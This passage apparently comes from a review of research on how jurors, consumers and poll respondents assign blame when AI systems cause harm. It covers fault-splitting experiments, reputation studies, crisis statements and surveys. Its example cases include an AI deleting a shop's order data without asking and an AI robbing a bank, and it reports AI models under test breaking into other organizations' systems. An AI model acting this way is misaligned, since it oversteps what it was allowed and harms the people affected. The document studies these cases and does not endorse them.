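- **Leaked Manuscript:** An author emails an unpublished novel to an editor, who uploads it to an AI for feedback instead of reading it. The deployer trains its AI on uploads by default. The AI later reproduces long excerpts for other users, who post them online, and the author loses a book deal.
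- **Data Loss:** A restaurant owner shares a server with a shop owner, who manages it without backups or clear labels. The restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website, and it deletes the shop's order data without asking.

Nguyen and colleagues wrote the first two cases so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm, and the last two so that it did.

Before judging anything, participants learned a simplified version of legal fault. An action counts as fault only if a reasonably careful party would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. A surgeon who infects a patient by operating with unwashed hands meets all three tests. In a practice problem, a pensioner loses $100,000 in benefits to identity theft. Living past retirement age was necessary for the loss, but it was neither careless nor likely to lead to identity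 theft. Publishing a Social Security number online meets all three tests.

Participants had to answer every question about this correctly before they could continue. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up. Everyone in the sample also had at least a bachelor's degree, so these jurors were probably better educated and more patient than typical jurors.

### Why most jurors did not blame the AI

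Of the 190 jurors who passed a check on the facts of both their cases, 69 (36.3%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Jurors gave the AI fault in 97 of 389 records, where a record is one juror's answers on one case. The share was about 40% for the leaked manuscript and 37% for the lost data, but only 16% for the kidnapping scam and 10% for the diet.

Some of these jurors treated the AI as an independent party. One gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to.

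In the basic version of Carro and Lagnado's bank hack, by contrast, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 on average, while most of the mock jurors gave the AI no blame. The difference is striking, even though an average blame rating and the share of jurors who blame an AI are different quantities.

The rating scales probably explain much of the difference. Carro and Lagnado used separate scales, so people could condemn the AI without lowering their ratings of anyone else. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, also used a separate scale for each party, and participants who thought a machine could be blamed rated the AI about as harshly as its developer and user. The mock jurors instead had to divide 100 points among the parties, as did participants in Joo's first study. Joo's participants gave the AI an average of 7.8% of the responsibility, compared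 with 40.5% for the programmer and 34.8% for the company. They had no training in legal fault, so their low rating of the AI suggests that a fixed total can keep its share low by itself.

The training may have lowered it further. It is odd to ask what a reasonably careful party would have done when the party is software, although a few jurors answered the question, and one wrote that the developer and the AI "both showed lack of care". The cases also differ, since Carro and Lagnado's AI robbed a bank, while the AI in the diet case gave safe advice with a warning. The experiment had no untrained group, so it cannot separate these influences.

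Perceived mind correlated only weakly with a juror's average fault for the AI (0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience), and both correlations could easily be due to chance. Joo found much stronger correlations, 0.36 and 0.39, but asked about the AI in the stories. Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems that participants used in their own lives, and 66% gave the lowest possible answer to both questions about pain and pleasure. A juror can think ChatGPT feels nothing and still see a fictional program that deletes a shop's records as willful.

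### How well the Path Model ordered the parties

Jurors also answered yes-or-no questions about each human or corporate party, based on the steps of the Path Model of Blame. The researchers used the answers to rank the parties. A party that caused nothing ranked lowest, and one that caused harm on purpose ranked highest. Parties that caused harm unintentionally fell in between, and ranked higher if they had an obligation to prevent the harm, the capacity to prevent it, or both.

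The ranking predicted fairly well who would get more fault. In the second phase, when two parties had both caused the harm by accident, the higher-ranked one received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs. Randomly shuffling each juror's percentages among the parties would have produced 58%. The model did much worse at predicting equal fault. Parties with identical answers received shares within 10 points of each other in only 37% of pairs, against 27% by chance. Only about 45% of records passed a stricter test, which required both the right order and similar shares for parties with identical answers.

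Yes-or-no answers about duty and prevention probably lose too much information. In the manuscript case, both the editor and the deployer had a duty to prevent the leak and a way to do it, but a juror may well think that an editor who uploads a friend's novel has broken the more serious duty. The 84% also comes from favorable conditions, because the survey described each factor in a sentence and asked about it just before jurors assigned fault. The percentages of fault they assigned mostly follow their answers about duty and prevention, but they might not have thought of those questions unprompted.

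### Where the AI's share went

In the first phase, three jurors each assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then had to reassign the AI's 15%, and each did it differently.

| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First juror: the deployer absorbs the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second juror: all three shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
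| Third juror: the victim and user gain, the deployer loses | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The second juror explained that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". The third went further and took 10 points off the deployer, although the deployer's AI was no longer part of the case.

Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when the AI's fault ends up with the victim or the user instead of the deployer, and they measure it in two ways. Write V₁, U₁ and A for the victim's, user's and AI's percentages in the first phase, and V₂ and U₂ for the victim's and user's percentages in the second. Absolute leakage is the number of points that the victim and user gain between them:

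(V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁)

This is zero for the first juror, 8 for the second and 25 for the third. Its baseline is a deployer that absorbs everything, much as an employer answers for an employee.

Proportional leakage is the number of points that the victim and user gain beyond what they would have if all three remaining shares grew in proportion to fill the gap:

(V₂ − 100V₁/(100 − A)) + (U₂ − 100U₁/(100 − A))

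Here 100V₁/(100 − A) is 11.8 and 100U₁/(100 − A) is 41.2. The second juror's leakage is now zero, apart from rounding, and the third's is about 17.

The researchers checked the victim and the user separately for leaked fault, allowing a margin of one point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger. By the absolute measure, fault leaked in 71 of 97 records (73%): to only the victim in 23, to only the user in 31, and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The proportional count excludes two records in which the AI had received all the fault, because the other parties had no shares to scale up.

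The gap matters because the two figures support different claims about jurors. Most of the jurors behind the 73% did not raise the victim's or user's fault beyond its proportional share, so that figure does not show that most people who blame an AI turn on the victim or user when they can no longer blame the AI. American courts and statutes also commonly scale up the other parties' shares to reallocate the share of a defendant who cannot pay. About a quarter of the records that blamed the AI came from the kidnapping and diet cases, in which the deployer had contributed nothing. Counting it as leakage when jurors do not shift the AI's fault to that deployer assumes that deployers should be held responsible for their AI even when they contributed nothing.

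The 27% is better evidence that some jurors come to see the victim or user as relatively more at fault, but it is also flawed, because it may include jurors who were only rounding. *Dividing Responsibility* (Votruba, 2020) found that people dividing responsibility for a car crash preferred multiples of ten. A juror who tried to scale up 10, 40 and 35 and settled on 15, 45 and 40 would count as shifting fault to the victim, because the margin in that case is only 1.5 points.

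The lack of a comparison group is more serious. Every juror lost the option of blaming the AI in the second phase, so nobody divided the fault a second time with the AI still available. Some people change their numbers whenever they have to think again. The survey reminded jurors of their earlier answers, so forgetting doesn't explain the changes, but reconsidering might explain some of them. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the 27% came from removing the AI.

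### What the percentages are worth in money

Leakage that is only proportional can still cost the victim a lot, depending on the state. Two kinds of rules turn percentages into money.

The first kind applies when the victim is partly at fault. Under comparative negligence, the court deducts the victim's share, so a victim with 10% of the fault for a $100,000 loss can recover at most $90,000. Under contributory negligence, a victim with even 1% recovers nothing. That older rule survives in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C., according to Justia's *Comparative & Contributory Negligence in Personal Injury Lawsuits*. If a jury in one of those places heard the pharmacy case and found the mother slightly negligent for not reading the leaflet, she would get nothing. Most states use modified comparative negligence, which deducts the victim's share but bars recovery if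 that share is too large. In the version that the mock jurors learned, a victim with 49% of the fault can recover $51,000 and a victim with 50% gets nothing. Votruba counted 10 states with that limit in 2019, and 23 more where a victim with exactly 50% could still recover.

The second kind matters when one defendant has no money. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, and the victim bears the loss if one cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any defendant with even a small share of the fault. A modified version allows this only against a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

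Suppose the editor in the manuscript case is broke and the deployer is rich. On a $100,000 loss, the three jurors' answers would give the author these amounts:

| Rules | First juror (10/55/35) | Second juror (12/47/41) | Third juror (25/30/45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, proportionate liability | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |
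| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability from 51% | $90,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Contributory negligence, proportionate liability | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The second juror only scaled the numbers up, but under the 51% rule that answer costs the author $43,000 more than the first juror's, because the deployer's share stays below the threshold. A lawyer for the author would therefore have good reason to care about absolute leakage, whatever it indicates about the juror's psychology.

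### Whether jurors change the facts to help the victim

Thresholds like these may give sympathetic jurors a reason to misreport fault. A juror who thinks the victim is half at fault, and then learns that half means no compensation, could write 49% instead. The third phase tested whether jurors did this. About two-thirds of the records came from jurors who learned a rule with a threshold, and the rest from jurors who learned only comparative negligence and proportionate liability.

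Few jurors crossed a threshold. Those who knew about one did so in 10 of 258 records (3.9%), and those who did not know did so in 3 of 131 (2.3%). None of the four threshold rules had a reliable effect alone. Pooling them gave a shift of 3.9 percentage points toward outcomes that favored the victim (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

None of the jurors who did cross the threshold mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51% after assuming, without any basis in the case, that the deployer had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated their earlier reasons.

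The experiment tested joint and several liability most clearly. In 58 records, jurors had found the deployer blameless and then learned that 1% of the fault could make it pay for everything. Only two then gave it any fault. The evidence on contributory negligence is much weaker, because only 23% of records had a victim's share that was above zero but low enough that jurors might realistically be tempted to reduce it to zero. All the jurors had also given a number before they heard the rule, and the survey showed them that number again. They may have kept it to stay consistent, which jurors who know the rule from the start would have no reason to do.

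Real jurors would also have to agree with one another, whereas these participants decided alone, from a paragraph of settled facts, without witnesses or lawyers. Individual answers to such questions vary widely. In Votruba's study, participants who thought the speeding driver was negligent assigned the driver an average of 63% of the fault, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Votruba also notes that jurors at the same trial rarely agree on their first vote. Discussion might correct a juror who had invented a fact to reach 51%, or it might lead other jurors to do the same.

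Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless propose, based on the results, that deployers and users who fail to take reasonable care with generative AI should be jointly and severally liable. They reason that users usually have less money than deployers, so a victim loses out when jurors shift fault to the user, and that jurors seem unlikely to blame an innocent deployer just to get the victim paid. The 58 records support the second point, at least for jurors who have already cleared the deployer. But joint and several liability only helps a victim collect what the defendants owe, so it would not have helped in the 23 records where jurors shifted the AI's fault to the victim alone.

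## Experiments on company reputation and company statements

A company can lose customers after an AI failure even if no victim sues. Marketing and communication researchers have studied whether the damage might be limited by the mistake coming from an algorithm instead of an employee, or by what the company says afterward. Most of their experiments measure how much people like the company or how angry they are. Only a few measure how much people blame it, and results for blame can differ from results for liking or anger.

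### How much an algorithm protects a brand

In eight experiments with 2,228 people, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi told some participants that an algorithm had made a harmful mistake and others that people had made it. Participants then rated the brand on scales such as "bad" to "good", had a chance to do something for it, or both.

| What went wrong | People | Measure | Algorithm's error | Human error | Gap |
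|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive headline in a charity campaign | 157 | Donation, out of 150 cents | 20.7 | 7.8 | 0.38 |
| Bad financial advice to poor couples | 233 | Pieces of career advice offered | 3.19 | 2.49 | 0.34 |
| Students' work lost in a computer lab | 177 | Share willing to start again | 64.3% | 42.1% | 22 points |
| Car recall over faulty cruise control | 251 | Brand rating | 4.59 | 4.17 | 0.25 |
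| Investment losses | 372 | Brand rating | 4.25 | 3.63 | 0.34 |
| Offensive tweets in users' timelines | 310 | Brand rating | 4.76 | 4.20 | 0.36 |
| Wrong test scores in university admissions | 400 | Brand rating | 4.46 | 3.99 | 0.30 |
| Unsuitable clothes from a personal stylist | 328 | Brand rating | 3.82 | 3.37 | 0.41 |

The last column gives the gap in standard deviations for every row except the students'. These figures are calculated from the published means, assuming the groups were of equal size. The gaps are modest. With a gap of 0.3, a random person from the algorithm group would rate the brand higher than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time. The last four experiments also included versions in which the advantage disappeared.

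In a separate experiment with 403 people, participants thought better of an investment company when its mistake came from an algorithm rather than a manager. When there was no mistake, they rated the company about equally whether it relied on algorithms or employees, so a general preference for companies that use algorithms does not explain the effect.

Two of the results should be read with some caution. The students were the only participants who experienced the failure themselves. They copied out a newspaper article, and the lab administrator then told them that either an algorithm error or a human error had lost their work. Those told of a human error may have blamed the lab's staff instead of Qualtrics, the maker of the survey software. For the career advice experiment, the manuscript reports an overall average of 2.52 pieces of advice and group averages of 3.19 and 2.49. These figures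 are hard to reconcile unless nearly everyone was in the human error group.

Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi used the car recall to test their explanation that people hold an algorithm less responsible because they see less agency in it. On seven-point scales, participants rated the algorithm lower than the employees on both agency (3.65 against 4.87) and responsibility (4.53 against 5.11).

This explanation accounts for only part of the effect. The brand scored 0.42 points higher when the algorithm was at fault, and 0.13 of those points arose because people saw less agency in the algorithm, held it less responsible, and so thought better of the brand. Agency also had an opposite effect. Among people who held the source of the error equally responsible, those who saw more agency in it liked the brand more. Since people saw less agency in the algorithm, this lowered the score of the brand with the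 faulty algorithm by about 0.38 points (the agency gap of 1.22 multiplied by 0.31). Something the researchers did not measure must therefore have strongly favored the algorithm, and they accept that other processes may be involved.

Participants also rated the responsibility of the algorithm or the employees, not that of the carmaker, Fiat Chrysler. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi note that they did not distinguish between blaming the algorithm, its designer and the company that chose to use it. Their experiments show that people think better of a company after an algorithm's mistake than after an employee's, but do not show that people blame the company less.

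### Four conditions that remove the protection

The last four experiments each changed one feature of the algorithm or its task. The table gives the brand ratings. In the bottom two rows, the employee did the same subjective or interactive task as the algorithm.

| Added feature | Algorithm without it | Algorithm with it | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human name, "Charles" | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
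| Machine learning | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| A subjective task (rating applicants' personalities) | 4.46 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| An interactive task (choosing clothes with the customer) | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.48 |

In three cases, an algorithm's error hurt the company's reputation about as much as an employee's did. The exception was the experiment with a subjective task, in which a university had wrongly rejected hundreds of Asian American applicants. Participants thought less of the university when an algorithm had marked the applicants down for traits such as likability and courage than when employees had.

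A modern chatbot tends to meet most of these conditions. It learns from data, it converses with the customer, it often has a name, and people ask it for advice and opinions. The pharmacy's chatbot would meet at least the first two, and the third if the chain had given it a name. It may not meet the last, because whether a drug is safe with high blood pressure is a fairly objective question. If the results carry over, saying that no employee was involved would do little to protect the chain. But these experiments predate ChatGPT, and they changed one feature at a time, so they did not test the features in combination.

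It is also unclear why the features mattered. In theory, they make an algorithm seem more human, but participants rated the source of the investment error as hardly more human when the program was named Charles (4.26 against 4.15 on a seven-point scale). The difference for machine learning (4.79 against 4.49) could be due to chance. Perhaps participants thought it frivolous for a company to give a first name to software that lost its customers' money.

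### Outrage at biased algorithms

People are also less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible than when a person is. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies, most of them based on a hiring tool that Amazon developed and then scrapped because it marked women down. In the main comparison, 770 people rated their outrage at such discrimination out of 100. Outrage averaged 61 when an algorithm had screened the applicants and 73 when a human resources specialist had, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist, and this statistically accounted for the difference.

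The first 240 participants showed no significant difference, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more. Adding participants after seeing a nonsignificant result raises the risk of a chance finding, but the risk seems small here because five other experiments produced the same effect. The effect ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations and was smallest in a sample of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population.

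These ratings concerned the discrimination itself. The advantage was much less clear when Bigman and colleagues asked about outrage at the company. In one study, 458 people rated their outrage before and after learning that the company's screening had kept women out.

| Outrage at the company, out of 100 | Algorithm screens applicants | Specialist screens applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Before participants learn of the discrimination | 24 | 11 |
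| After they learn of it | 65 | 60 |

Outrage rose less for the company that used a hiring algorithm, but it started higher because people already disliked the use of an algorithm for hiring. That company's final outrage score was also higher, though the difference was not statistically significant, so a larger sample would probably not have shown an advantage for it. But participants had just reported their first impressions, which may have influenced their second ratings.

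In another study, participants compared two companies that had discriminated, side by side, and rated how much each deserved blame and punishment and how angry they were at it. The company that used an algorithm scored slightly lower on these ratings, at 54 against 60. It also got less credit when its hiring favored gender equality. This is some of the most direct evidence that using an algorithm can reduce the blame a company receives, but the difference is small and the ratings combined blame with anger.

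The largest difference was in legal liability. Among 225 men, the average rating of the company's liability for intentional discrimination was 49 when an algorithm had done the screening and 67 when a specialist had. The participants had a good reason to distinguish the two, because they had read in the survey that the claim required proof of intentional prejudice. The result does not show that they would excuse the company from a claim of negligence, which requires no such motive.

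People who are less outraged by an incident may still want the company to do as much about it. In a survey of 155 employees at Norwegian technology firms, participants were less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination than by a human's. But they did not differ significantly in how strongly they thought the company should apologize, investigate and try to hire more women. With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate difference in these demands. The gap in outrage was largest among employees who said they knew most about AI, so it does not seem to come from ignorance about algorithms.

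Two smaller studies suggest that anger follows a similar pattern outside hiring. *Blame games*, an experiment with 250 people, found that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether minor or severe. Most such studies ask onlookers, but *For Me or Against Me?* examined people who received an unfavorable decision themselves. They considered the decision fairer and reacted less negatively when it came from an AI.

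Human-like features affected outrage differently from brand ratings. Bigman and colleagues told some participants that the hiring algorithm developed tastes and opinions "just like a human". Those participants thought it more prejudiced than the others did (60 versus 46 out of 100) but were no more outraged. The researchers suggest that human-like features also encourage trust and forgiveness, which offset the suspicion of prejudice.

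Information about the people who built the algorithm mattered more. When participants read that its programmers worked for a company hostile to women, they were as outraged as they were at a human who discriminated. When they read that the developer treated men and women equally, they were much less outraged. People seem to use what they know about a developer to judge what its software was trying to do. A developer known for carelessness may therefore benefit little from the idea that its AI meant no harm.

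### When a machine's failure falls on the company

According to the review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, when a service robot makes a mistake that costs a customer money, people hold it less responsible than they would a human worker and say the company should bear more of the responsibility. The review suggests that people think a robot has less control over its task.

The robot research and the brand experiments may conflict less than they seem to. In both, people held the machine less responsible than a human. But the robot studies measured how responsible people held the company, while Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi measured how good or desirable people found the brand. A hotel guest could hold the hotel fully responsible for a robot that spilled coffee on a laptop, and still like the hotel better than if a careless waiter had spilled it.

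*The Clinician's Veto* (2026) asked people to rate responsibility from 0 to 5 after an AI agent issued a prescription that harmed a patient. In most scenarios they held organizations more responsible than individuals, and they held patients least responsible. When the agent had not referred the case to a clinician, people rated the organization behind the AI 0.29 points more responsible if the agent had been highly confident than if it had been unsure. The study had no scenario in which a human prescriber made the same mistake alone, so it doesn't show whether using an AI increased the responsibility people assigned to the organization. The results do suggest that people would hold the companies in the pharmacy case more responsible than the mother.

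Torkestani and Mansouri propose that responsibility depends on who technically caused an incident, who dealt with the customer and who had a duty to oversee the system. This would explain both sets of findings, since an algorithm could soften reactions to a company in some settings, while a failed robot or chatbot could shift responsibility toward the company in others. In the pharmacy case, the chain put its own name on the chatbot and used it to speak to customers, so people might see the reply as the chain's own advice.

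This is plausible, but the theory was drawn from a review of earlier research, so its fit with that research doesn't test it. To test it properly, researchers would have to predict in advance which arrangements protect a company. For example, they could show people the same wrong advice about a decongestant from a pharmacist, a simple lookup tool or a fluent chatbot, and ask separately how much they blame the machine, the pharmacy chain and the developer. If the theory is right, people should blame the chain more when the chatbot has a larger role in dealing with customers, even if the technical cause stays the same.

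### What a company gains by promising supervision

Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi advise managers to emphasize the algorithm's role after an error, unless one of their four conditions applies. Their main experiments do not test that advice, because no company in them attributes an error to an algorithm in front of an audience that might doubt the claim.

In 2017, after an algorithm error at Facebook led to the display of anti-Semitic ads, the company's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised "more human review and oversight". To see how such promises affect reputation, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi told 368 people about the Fiat Chrysler recall, then told them the company would increase either managerial or technological supervision of its manufacturing.

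| Brand rating | Promise of technological supervision | Promise of human supervision |
|---|---|---|
| After an algorithm's error | 4.71 | 4.13 |
| After an employee's error | 4.15 | 4.63 |

Everyone in this experiment who read about the recall also read a promise of supervision, so the table alone cannot show whether promising technological supervision helped the brand or promising human supervision hurt it. The earlier recall experiment used nearly the same story without a promise, and the brand scored 4.59 after the algorithm's error. That rough comparison suggests that promising technological supervision made little difference and promising human supervision hurt the brand. The promise of human supervision may have reminded people that humans could have been supervising the algorithm all along, which under the Path Model would give them a reason to blame the company.

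Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi conclude that companies should publicize technological supervision of their algorithms but not human supervision, although they acknowledge that human supervision may be what fixes the problem. They base this advice on a single experiment about a car part. Following it may protect a brand, but it would also give customers a less accurate idea of how the company had responded.

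### Denial, excuse and apology

Choi (2024), in *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication*, compared nine versions of a company's response to an AI crisis in an experiment with 532 people. The invented company, Hexxa, denied responsibility, made an excuse or apologized, three responses drawn from situational crisis communication theory (SCCT). Each response had three versions that differed in how much they reflected an ethics of care, an approach that emphasizes concern for the people affected.

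Apologies improved the company's reputation and its relationship with the public more than denials or excuses did. Expressing a high level of care helped whichever response the company gave, and even a low level made some difference compared with none. This supports the common intuition that companies should apologize and sound concerned, at least if they want people to think well of them.

Choi also reports that the direct effects of the three responses were often not statistically significant. A direct effect here is what remains after the researcher accounts for the public's relationship with the company. An apology could still improve a company's reputation indirectly, by improving that relationship.

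The sample size also limits which effects the study could detect. If the 532 people were divided evenly, there were about 177 for each type of response but only 59 for each of the nine versions. A comparison between two groups of 177 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. With two groups of 59, the difference would have to be about 0.5 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. Comparisons between single versions could therefore easily have missed effects as large as those in the brand experiments.

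Choi's main outcomes were people's relationship with the company, its reputation and their intention to support it, not blame. The difference matters especially for apologies, because a company that apologizes usually accepts at least some responsibility. People may blame it as much as before, or more, and still respect it for admitting responsibility. An improvement in reputation is therefore poor evidence that an apology has reduced blame.

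Torkestani and Mansouri recommend that companies do more than apologize, an approach they call "accountable transparency". The company would promptly explain what happened in terms people can understand, acknowledge its part, offer a remedy, show evidence that it has corrected the problem and give people a way to challenge the outcome. For the pharmacy, this could mean warning other customers about the decongestant, paying the mother's costs and publishing the results of new tests. The proposal still needs testing, and its parts may affect different outcomes. If the chain gave a clear account of its own failures, people might blame it more but find its next statement more credible.

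### Calling a crash a technical problem

*Examining AI Crisis Strategies and Communication Effectiveness Through Situational Crisis Communication Theory* (Wu, 2025) directly measured how responsible participants held a company for a crash modeled on the 2018 Uber accident in Tempe. The experiment collected 402 valid responses. The news report and the company's statement each presented the crash as either a technical or an ethical problem. Neither presentation significantly changed how responsible participants held the company.

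This result fits poorly with SCCT, which predicts that people will hold a company less responsible for a technical error than for a management misdeed. If people were strongly influenced by the company's account, calling the crash a technical error should have helped the company. Wu suggests that responsibility for AI failures is too ambiguous, and the public too skeptical of its sources, for a short text to settle who is responsible.

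The sample was large enough that the study would probably have detected a strong effect. With about 200 people on each side of a comparison, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.28 standard deviations, but it could easily miss a weaker effect, such as the 0.25 gap in the car recall experiment. A nonsignificant result like this is better evidence that such statements have little effect than that they have none.

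The wording may also have made a difference hard to detect. "Technical" and "ethical" describe kinds of problem without identifying who is at fault. A person could call a crash technical and still blame the company for putting an unsafe car on the road. A statement that blamed the safety driver or a sensor supplier would have been a stronger test of whether a company can shift blame.

Wu's results connect judgments of responsibility to what customers may do. Participants who thought the company had more control over the crisis felt less sympathy for it. Those who thought the damage was more severe felt more anger and moral outrage, and those emotions went with a stronger intention to boycott. But the experiment did not vary control or severity, so it cannot show that these judgments caused the emotions. People who already disliked the company might have given harsher answers to every question.

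### Blaming the customer politely

Some companies respond to an AI failure by blaming the people who used the system. Prahl and Goh, who reviewed company responses to real failures, call this "mirroring". Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, tested whether expressing empathy makes mirroring more acceptable.

They first showed 58 Americans a newspaper report about a company's failed chatbot, with arguments for blaming the company, its customers, the chatbot or the developer. Participants disagreed about who was responsible, but said that a response with empathy dealt with the situation better than one without it.

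A second study used an invented airline and had 586 participants. Each participant read a news story that blamed one of the same four parties. In every version, the airline then blamed its customers, with or without expressing empathy for them.

| Airline's reputation, out of 7 | News story blamed customers | News story blamed another party |
|---|---|---|
| Airline blames customers without empathy | 3.96 | 3.46 |
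| Airline blames customers with empathy | 4.28 | 4.29 |

The airline's reputation was about the same whichever party the news had blamed, as long as its statement showed empathy for its customers. Among statements without empathy, those that contradicted the news left the airline with the worst reputation. Participants also felt more empathy for the airline when it showed empathy for its customers, which may explain why they rated it higher.

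Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that blaming customers with empathy can significantly reduce the damage to a company's reputation, but this is true only in comparison with blaming them coldly. The study did not test what happens when the airline apologizes, stays silent or accepts responsibility, so it cannot show that blaming customers works better than any of those. Even with the empathetic statement, the airline's reputation scored close to the middle of the scale.

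The researchers mainly measured the airline's reputation and participants' empathy for it. They also checked whether participants recognized whom the news story blamed, but this does not show that participants came to blame the customers themselves. Readers may have rejected the airline's explanation and still preferred the politer version of it. Similarly, if the pharmacy chain told the son that it was deeply sorry about his mother but that he should have phoned a pharmacist, people might find the statement less offensive but no more convincing.

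Employees can also shift blame. *AI as A Scapegoat* (2025) examines human customer service agents who blame the chatbot they work with, using data from a Chinese company on the shopping platform Taobao. The data may be valuable because they come from real service conversations, in which customers have actual problems to solve.

None of these experiments on statements includes a deployer that blames the developer that supplied its AI. This would be an obvious defense for the pharmacy chain, and it might be true. Customers might accept it if the developer had hidden a known fault, or they might decide that the chain should have chosen its supplier more carefully. To find out, researchers would have to measure blame for both companies and vary whether the accusation later proves correct.

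## What people say in surveys and interviews

If a pharmacy chain blamed the developer for its chatbot's mistake, many people would probably still blame the chain. The polling company YouGov asked more than 18,000 people in 17 markets who should be most to blame when AI chatbots give inaccurate information. Of those surveyed, 54% chose "the company using the chatbot", 26% chose the chatbot's developer, 3% chose the customers, and 3% thought nobody was to blame.

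YouGov ran the survey after an airline's chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger a discount, a case that made news in early 2024. Respondents were therefore thinking about chatbots that give bad information, not AI agents that delete files or break into computers.

YouGov also asked whether companies should generally be responsible for incorrect information on their chatbots and websites.

| Share who hold the company responsible | Chatbot | Website | Gap |
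|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 markets | 71% | 79% | 8 points |
| Great Britain | 81% | 88% | 7 points |
| United States | 74% | 79% | 5 points |
| France | 57% | 67% | 10 points |

The British were 24 percentage points more likely than the French to hold a company responsible for its chatbot, but they were also 21 points more likely to hold it responsible for its website, so most of the difference between the two countries has little to do with AI. India (63%) and Germany (64%) were also near the bottom for chatbots, while Australia (80%) and Hong Kong (78%) were near the top. The survey does not show whether these gaps come from law, attitudes to business or how people in each country tend to answer surveys.

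Across all markets, 76% held companies responsible for mistakes by customer service staff, 5 points more than for chatbots. This small gap is consistent with the brand experiments, in which an algorithm's error did less damage than an employee's. But people held companies most responsible for their websites, which have no mind, so a lack of perceived mind cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps people assume that somebody at the company wrote and approved the website's text, whereas a chatbot generates its replies on the spot.

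### Polls since AI models broke into real companies' systems

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI models under test had entered other organizations' computer systems. YouGov then asked Britons who bears the most responsibility for incidents like this. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the AI, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had entered. Another 14% did not know. The share choosing the AI company was nearly the same in every age group, but people over 65 were more likely than others to choose the researchers or engineers (21%, against 10 to 14%).

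Britons mostly wanted outsiders to enforce the rules. Sixty-four percent said companies should be legally liable for damage their AI causes, and 61% supported stricter regulation of testing. Fewer supported independent audits before deployment (42%) or voluntary codes and self-regulation (24%).

American pollsters asked more about fears and policy than about who was responsible for the break-ins. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) found that 86% of Americans would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them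 down, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Americans wanted strict AI rules before the break-ins, so these figures may not be a reaction to them. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that in a survey of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, 89% wanted to make AI companies publish their safety test results, and the same share wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models. Support was almost equal among Democrats and Republicans. With support already so high, an incident could hardly have raised it much further.

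Other measures also moved little. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Lange reported that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but the September poll alone had a margin of error of 3 points. Even a clear rise would have been hard to attribute to the break-ins, because an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned that month over fears of human extinction and AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

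Quinnipiac University came closest to asking Americans to choose between human malice and AI acting on its own. More were concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing harm (33%). Still, in a poll that month for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Both questions concern the future, so someone who mainly fears criminals using chatbots could still think that the AI acted on its own in this summer's break-ins.

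### How the list of answers shapes the result

In YouGov's 17-market survey, 54% thought the company using the chatbot was most to blame, but 71% thought companies should be responsible for their chatbots' mistakes. The question about who was most to blame allowed only one answer, so the difference probably includes people who chose the developer but still held the company responsible. By the same logic, the 26% who chose the developer are not the only people who think it did something wrong, and more people than the 3% who chose the customer may think the customer should have checked.

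Few of these figures show how many people would blame the AI itself. YouGov's four published answers for the 17 markets add up to 86%. The other 14% may not have known, or some may have chosen the AI. In the British poll, the published answers add up to 99%, so either "the AI" was not an option or almost nobody picked it. The first seems much more likely, since many of the mock jurors gave an AI some of the fault.

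Adding "the AI" to the list might still change the results less than the bank hack experiments suggest, because participants in those experiments could blame every party heavily. People who would blame both an AI and its maker may choose the maker if they can choose only one.

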